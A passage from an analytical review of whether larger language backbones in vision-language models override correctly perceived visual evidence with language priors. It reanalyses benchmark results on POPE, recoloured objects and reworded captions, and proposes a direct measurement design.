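It doesn't establish a visual cause either. CLIP answers "yes" when similarity passes a threshold, and the threshold here was evidently loose. The rates imply a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of −1.6, so CLIP could tell present from absent objects to some extent, and a stricter threshold would have rejected more of the absent ones. The test also uses CLIP's single summary vector for the whole picture, whereas LLaVA's backbone receives 576 patch vectors, which might preserve details that the summary loses, such as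 a small fork.

In *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?*, Oh and Hwang (2026) used a benchmark of captions, some containing hallucinated objects, and scored each caption by its similarity to the image. Adding the similarity of the individual nouns to that of the whole caption improved accuracy by 39.6% without further training, so the encoder must already have contained information that the usual score missed. Oh and Hwang conclude that the encoder's capacity is not necessarily a major limit on detecting hallucination. Because the task was matching captions to images, the result doesn't show that a language backbone receives the same information in a usable form.

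This gap between the encoder and the backbone is a general problem for the first premise. When Gideoni and colleagues' model called a zebra a giraffe, the encoder's features contained the right answer, but training had never connected them with the word "zebra", so the backbone had registered nothing for its prior to override. Xu and colleagues' encoder swaps show that some other errors come from missing visual detail. The first premise is therefore true of some errors, but nobody has established what share of invented objects it holds for.

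### Whether wrong answers follow the text

Ren and colleagues also compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's probabilities with and without the picture. Write $p_m$ for the distribution over answers given the picture and the question, and $p_u$ for the distribution given the question alone. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

$$D(p_m \,\|\, p_u) = \sum_y p_m(y)\,\ln\frac{p_m(y)}{p_u(y)}.$$

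The difference between the model's output with the image and its text-only output is zero when the image changes nothing. It averaged 0.46 for wrong answers and 1.20 for the rest, so wrong answers were closer to the text-only output. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that the language prior dominates in those cases.

Uncertainty alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" equal probability without a picture. It gives the right answer a probability of 95% with a clear picture, for a divergence of 0.49, and 65% with a blurry one, for a divergence of 0.05. Ren and colleagues draw each answer at random from the model's probabilities in their standard setting, so this model is wrong on 5% of clear pictures and 35% of blurry ones. Most of its errors come from blurry pictures and have a low divergence, even though its prior favours neither answer.

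The real text-only answers were close to this example. Without the picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 47.6% on the random questions, slightly below chance, and answered yes to about 48% of them. A better test of the second premise would compare answers one by one. If the prior causes errors, the model's wrong answers should match its text-only answers much more often than guesses would.

Ren and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They define hallucination as an answer that is nearly independent of the image, and they equate the answer's dependence on the image, the mutual information $I(y;v \mid x)$, with the average divergence. The two are equal only if $p_u$ is the average of $p_m$ over all images, but a model run without an image may behave differently from that average.

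 In general,

$$\mathbb{E}_v\big[D(p_m \,\|\, p_u)\big] = I(y;v \mid x) + D(\bar p \,\|\, p_u),$$

where $\bar p$ is that average. A large divergence can therefore mean that the picture matters, or that the model behaves oddly without one. The definition also separates hallucination from error. A model that ignores the picture and always says yes hallucinates on every POPE question by this standard, though half of its answers are right.

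Their remedy, a decoding method called NoLan, provides a third piece of evidence. It changes the model's scores for each token (its logits, $l_m$ with the picture and $l_u$ without) to

$$l = l_m + \alpha\,(l_m - l_u),$$

which lowers tokens that the text alone favours. With $\alpha = 1$, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the random questions rises from 83.3% to 86.5%. A variant that sets a larger $\alpha$ when the two distributions are close reaches 87.0%.

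The gain may come mainly from sharpening the answer probabilities rather than from removing the prior. When the text-only scores are neutral, the formula with $\alpha = 1$ doubles the gap between "yes" and "no", so a 65% probability of the right answer becomes 78%. If answers are sampled, this alone prevents many errors. On the adversarial questions, the better variant raises F1 from 77.6% to 82.3%. Jayakumar and Thilak got 82.2% from the unmodified model by comparing the scores of its "yes" and "no" tokens, which involves no sampling. Their set-up differed in other ways, but always taking the more probable answer may achieve most of what NoLan does here.

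In longer answers, the text-only and full distributions grow closer as the model writes. Their divergence averages 1.36 at the first token and about 0.4 from the ninth onwards. Part of this decline is harmless, because the text-only run also receives the words already written, and a word such as "bear" carries information about the picture.

The clearest evidence that language models override the image comes from rewording captions. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* asks models to fill in a blank in a caption and uses separate yes/no questions to check what they recognise in the picture. In one pair of captions, a girl is smelling a mushroom that a woman is holding either "up to her" or "in front of her". The rewording weakens the text-only preference for a wrong word, but the models still answer the yes/no questions correctly. Across 100 such pairs for each of five models, the study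 shows that weakening this preference can change the final word. Poor vision is an unlikely explanation because the picture and the model's yes/no answers stay the same. The researchers built the pairs to show that such cases exist, so the pairs don't measure how common they are.

### Skill at using the prior is different from override

A study of recoloured objects seems at first to show that the prior grows stronger with model size. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures such as a blue strawberry and asked what colour the strawberry is "here" and what colour a strawberry is "usually". The table gives the share of correct answers to the second question, which requires the model to ignore the picture.

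| Model | Gives the usual colour when asked for it |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55.7% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 32.4% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 44.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21.7% |

In both families with two sizes, the larger model is better at giving the usual colour, "red", which is the right answer to this question. Override would mean answering "red" when asked about the strawberry in the picture, and all five models answered that question correctly at least 86% of the time. The smaller models typically make the opposite mistake, answering with the blue in the picture when the question asks for the usual colour. The rise from 17.7% to 55.7% shows that the larger Qwen model is better at using the source of information that the question calls for.

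The same ability could still affect answers to questions about the picture, so Lietzow and colleagues traced how the prior reaches the answer. They searched for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, whose activity could switch the answer from one colour to the other. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads had a marked effect, and most of these were in the second half of the network. They then zeroed the output of the heads that promoted the switch.

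| Model | Heads silenced | "Usually" answers that changed | "Here" answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 9 | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| PaliGemma 2 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma 2 10B | 12 | 88.7% | 1.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 75.0% | 7.5% |

Without these heads, models asked for the usual colour mostly gave the colour in the picture, while answers about the picture hardly changed. The models thus seem to give the visual answer by default and to need these heads to answer from stored knowledge. One would expect the opposite if the prior always influenced the output. On a second set of odd pictures, such as a snowplow clearing sand, the difference was smaller but in the same direction in all five models.

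In Qwen's larger model, the route is also spread more widely across heads. Of the answers that changed when all 21 heads were silenced, 85.5% did not change when any one head was silenced alone. In the smaller PaliGemma model, silencing a single head changed 58.7% of the "usually" answers. A more redundant route might make the prior harder to switch off, but only two model families have two sizes, and neither shows the prior interfering with answers to questions about the picture.

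These mechanism tests are limited because Lietzow and colleagues used only pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly, which excluded every case of override. For Qwen's 3B model, that left 73 of 467 pictures. The tests show how models keep the two sources apart when they succeed, but failures might work differently. A strawberry that fills the picture is also much stronger evidence than an empty patch of desk where a keyboard would usually be.

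### POPE errors in smaller and larger models

POPE allows a rough test of override because the prior favours a wrong "yes" more strongly on its adversarial questions than on its random ones. If larger backbones override the image more often, their false-alarm rate should rise more from random to adversarial questions than that of smaller backbones. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the precision and recall that Ren and colleagues report for two pairs of models.

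| Model | False alarms, random | False alarms, adversarial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.2% | 14.8% | 8.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.9% | 13.5% | 6.7 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 17.8% | 27.3% | 9.6 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 11.5% | 22.6% | 11.2 |

With a larger backbone, the difference shrinks by about 2 points in LLaVA and grows by a little under 2 in InstructBLIP. Both changes are small enough to be chance, so the test shows no consistent trend, though it could miss a small one. Even a clear increase in the difference would be ambiguous, because a larger backbone might also output "keyboard" more often when the visual features don't show clearly what is on the desk.

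Another test is whether suppressing the prior helps larger models more. Ren and colleagues note that NoLan's improvements are especially large in larger models, which holds for three of the four pairs they tested on the random questions.

| Model family | Accuracy gain, smaller model | Accuracy gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B, 13B) | +3.7 | +5.4 |
| InstructBLIP (7B, 13B) | +5.0 | +6.5 |
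| Qwen2.5-VL (3B, 7B) | +3.4 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2-VL (2B, 7B) | +6.4 | +2.5 |

At face value, this modestly supports the third premise. However, the sharpening effect could also differ between sizes, and accuracy can rise while hallucination gets worse. Without NoLan, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered yes for 0.5% of absent objects and missed 32% of present ones. NoLan cut the misses to 16% but raised the false alarms to 6.4%. Accuracy improved by 4.9 points because the model answered yes more often, but it also reported about twelve times as many absent objects as before.

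Before this change, the 7B model was less accurate than the 3B model (83.7% against 87.3%) because it answered "yes" less readily, not because it overrode the image more often. It hallucinated far less than the 3B model, which reported 7.3% of absent objects as present.

A test of size estimation, rather than hallucination, suggests that larger models can depend more on the image. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open models to estimate the size of objects in photographs, with everything greyed out except either the object in question or a different one. Showing the wrong object clearly lowered accuracy in 8 models. The larger models lost the most, including a 20.3-point drop for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. A model that relied on the object's name in the question would have lost little accuracy.

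The object's own pixels were also more useful than a random patch of the same area for 6 of the 12 models, all among the larger ones. The smallest models had much less accuracy to lose, and the comparison mixes model families, so it can't isolate the effect of backbone size. Strong priors remain valuable in this task. A text-only language model came within 10% of the true size on 36.9% of questions about cluttered scenes, compared with 30.8% for the best open model given the images.

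### Errors after correct perception

*When Words Speak Louder than Images* comes closest to reporting an override rate by model size. For each caption, the researchers checked whether a model recognised the missing item, connected it with the right people or things, and rejected a misleading alternative. If women play soccer while men play volleyball, the model should answer yes to "Are the women playing soccer?" and no to "Are the women playing volleyball?" The table counts wrong completions among the captions for which a model passed every check. A strong prior means the text-only model assigned its preferred wrong word at least 99 times the probability of the correct one. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

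| Model | Captions with all probes right | Wrong, weaker prior | Wrong, strong prior | Wrong, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 193 | 1 of 58 (1.7%) | 6 of 135 (4.4%) | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 935 | 11 of 185 (5.9%) | 58 of 750 (7.7%) | 7.4% |
| OneVision 1.5 4B | 142 | 1 of 43 (2.3%) | 10 of 99 (10.1%) | 7.7% |
| OneVision 1.5 8B | 170 | 4 of 54 (7.4%) | 11 of 116 (9.5%) | 8.8% |

In both families, the larger model makes more errors after correct perception. In Gemma the rate doubles, and the increase is about 2.4 standard errors from zero. This is the best support these studies provide for the third premise.

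The details fit the premise less well. If a stronger prior were responsible, the increase should be largest where the prior strongly favours the wrong word. In both families, however, the increase is larger where the prior does not strongly favour it, and in OneVision the rate with a strong prior falls slightly. These rates are based on very few errors, so the pattern is tentative. A regression on all captions shows the opposite pattern, in which a strong prior is somewhat more negatively associated with correctness in the larger model of each family (coefficients of −1.91 against −1.74 for Gemma, and −3.71 against −3.01 for OneVision).

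The higher overall rate in Gemma may be a selection effect, because the 12B model passed the probes on nearly five times as many captions and the additional ones are probably harder. A fair comparison would include only captions for which both sizes passed every probe. The table may also count some errors that are not overrides, since the wrong words need not be the ones the prior favoured.

Lucky answers to the probes could matter as well. Suppose that the true override rate is 5%, that models are wrong half the time when they haven't perceived the evidence, and that 5% of the captions with correct probes are lucky passes. The apparent override rate is then

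$$0.95 \times 5\% + 0.05 \times 50\% = 7.25\%.$$

A few lucky passes could therefore account for most of the gap in Gemma. The researchers write that language bias is more persistent in smaller models, while larger ones can often use the picture to correct a misleading preference. That is compatible with the table, because a larger model can make fewer errors overall and still have a higher error rate among the captions it perceives correctly.

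### What better perception is worth

To see how perception and override combine, let $p$ be the probability that the model perceives the relevant evidence, $g$ its error rate when it doesn't, and $o$ the override rate when it does. Then

$$\text{error} = (1-p)\,g + p\,o.$$

A better encoder that raises $p$ by $\Delta p$ lowers the error rate by

$$(g-o)\,\Delta p.$$

A better encoder helps less when the language model overrides the image more often, so more frequent override in larger models could lead to diminishing returns. But other changes can have the same effect. In the invented examples below, the first row describes a small backbone, and each of the other rows describes a possible large one.

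| Backbone | $p$, weak to strong encoder | $g$ | $o$ | Error, weak encoder | Error, strong encoder | Encoder gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 18.5% | 14.0% | 4.5 |
| Large, more override | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 25.5% | 22.0% | 3.5 |
| Large, better guesses | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 15.5% | 12.0% | 3.5 |
| Large, poorer perception | 0.544 to 0.622 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 25.5% | 22.0% | 3.5 |
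| Large, stronger prior | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 31.5% | 26.0% | 5.5 |

The encoder's gain falls from 4.5 points to 3.5 whether the larger model overrides the image more often or guesses better, so the interaction alone can't identify override. The overall error rates distinguish these two cases, but they can't distinguish more override from poorer perception, because both give the same four error rates once the small backbone's are included. Poorer perception is quite possible in a larger model whose projector has had too little training.

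The last row describes pictures that contradict the prior. For these pictures, a stronger prior makes the model override evidence it has perceived more often, and guess wrong more often when it hasn't perceived the evidence. If the rate of wrong guesses rises more than the rate of override, a better encoder helps a large backbone more than a small one. Larger backbones could therefore override more often and still produce the pattern that the complementarity claim predicts.

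The formula also shows how much perception must improve to offset a rise in override. With $p = 0.8$, $g = 0.5$ and $o = 0.05$, the error rate is 14%. If the larger backbone has $o = 0.08$, the error rate stays at 14% when $p$ rises to about 0.86. Small improvements in perception can cancel fairly large relative increases in override because the model errs much more often on objects it doesn't perceive than on those it does.

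Gemma 3 illustrates the trade-off. The 12B model passed all the probes on 742 more captions than the 4B model, while its higher error rate on the captions it passed adds about 35 errors. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, since the 4B model must have completed many captions correctly despite failing a probe. Some of the 4B model's probe failures may also reflect a bias toward answering yes, because the correct answer to the misleading questions is always no. Still, the fourth premise requires the larger model to lose more through override than it gains through better perception, and nothing here suggests that it does.

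### How to measure override directly

Separating $p$, $g$ and $o$ takes three measurements on the same questions:

- The model's answer without the picture shows which answer the prior favours.
- A picture that contradicts that answer makes it possible to tell whether the model followed the prior or the image.
- A separate probe checks whether the model has perceived the contradicting evidence.

Pictures that agree with the language model's prior can't show whether the model overrides the image. If a picture shows a keyboard on a desk and the model is asked whether there is a keyboard, both the picture and the prior support "yes", so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. Meivar and colleagues similarly note that when part of a picture is hidden, the answer may stay the same either because the model didn't use that part or because something else supported the same answer.

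The override rate is then the share of correctly perceived pictures on which the model still gives the answer it gave from text alone. Researchers should compare sizes only on pictures that models of every size perceive correctly, and use several probes, or differently worded ones, to make it less likely that a model passes by guessing. If a probe puts a question to the same backbone, the backbone's prior can influence that answer too. A small classifier trained on the backbone's internal features would be a useful second check, though it might find information that the backbone never uses.

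An experiment comparing override rates between models needs a lot of data because overrides are rare. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an override rate of 5% from one of 8%, it needs about 1,050 correctly perceived pictures per model if the samples are independent. No model in the caption study had that many.

The prompt also has to stay the same, because it can change how much a model relies on its prior rather than the image. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, the study that tests models on animals with unusual numbers of legs, finds that demonstrations in the prompt can shift models towards the image. If larger models learn more from such demonstrations, they could override the image less often than smaller models when given demonstrations, even if they override it more often without them.

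In Ren and colleagues' results, the evaluation settings can change which model size scores higher. With one set of question wording and decoding settings, LLaVA-1.5 averages 81.4% on POPE with the 7B backbone and 81.9% with the 13B one. With another set, the 7B version averages 64.9% and the 13B version 63.8%.

### The override claim

Language models do sometimes override the image, but the evidence doesn't show that larger ones do so more often. The rewording experiments are good evidence that a prior can change an answer even when the model has perceived the image correctly. The main evidence for an effect of size is that Gemma 3 12B has a higher error rate after correct probes, but this may only reflect harder captions. The POPE false alarms show no consistent trend with size, and in the tests with recoloured objects, larger models are better at using prior knowledge when asked for it.

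Larger language models may still override the image modestly more often. Most of these comparisons involve two sizes of a model with at most 13 billion parameters, and few test pictures that contradict the prior. An easy first step would be to run the three measurements on the Gemma 3 models, using only the captions that both sizes perceive correctly. If the 12B model still made twice as many errors, and its wrong words matched its text-only answers, that would be the first solid evidence that larger models override the image more often.
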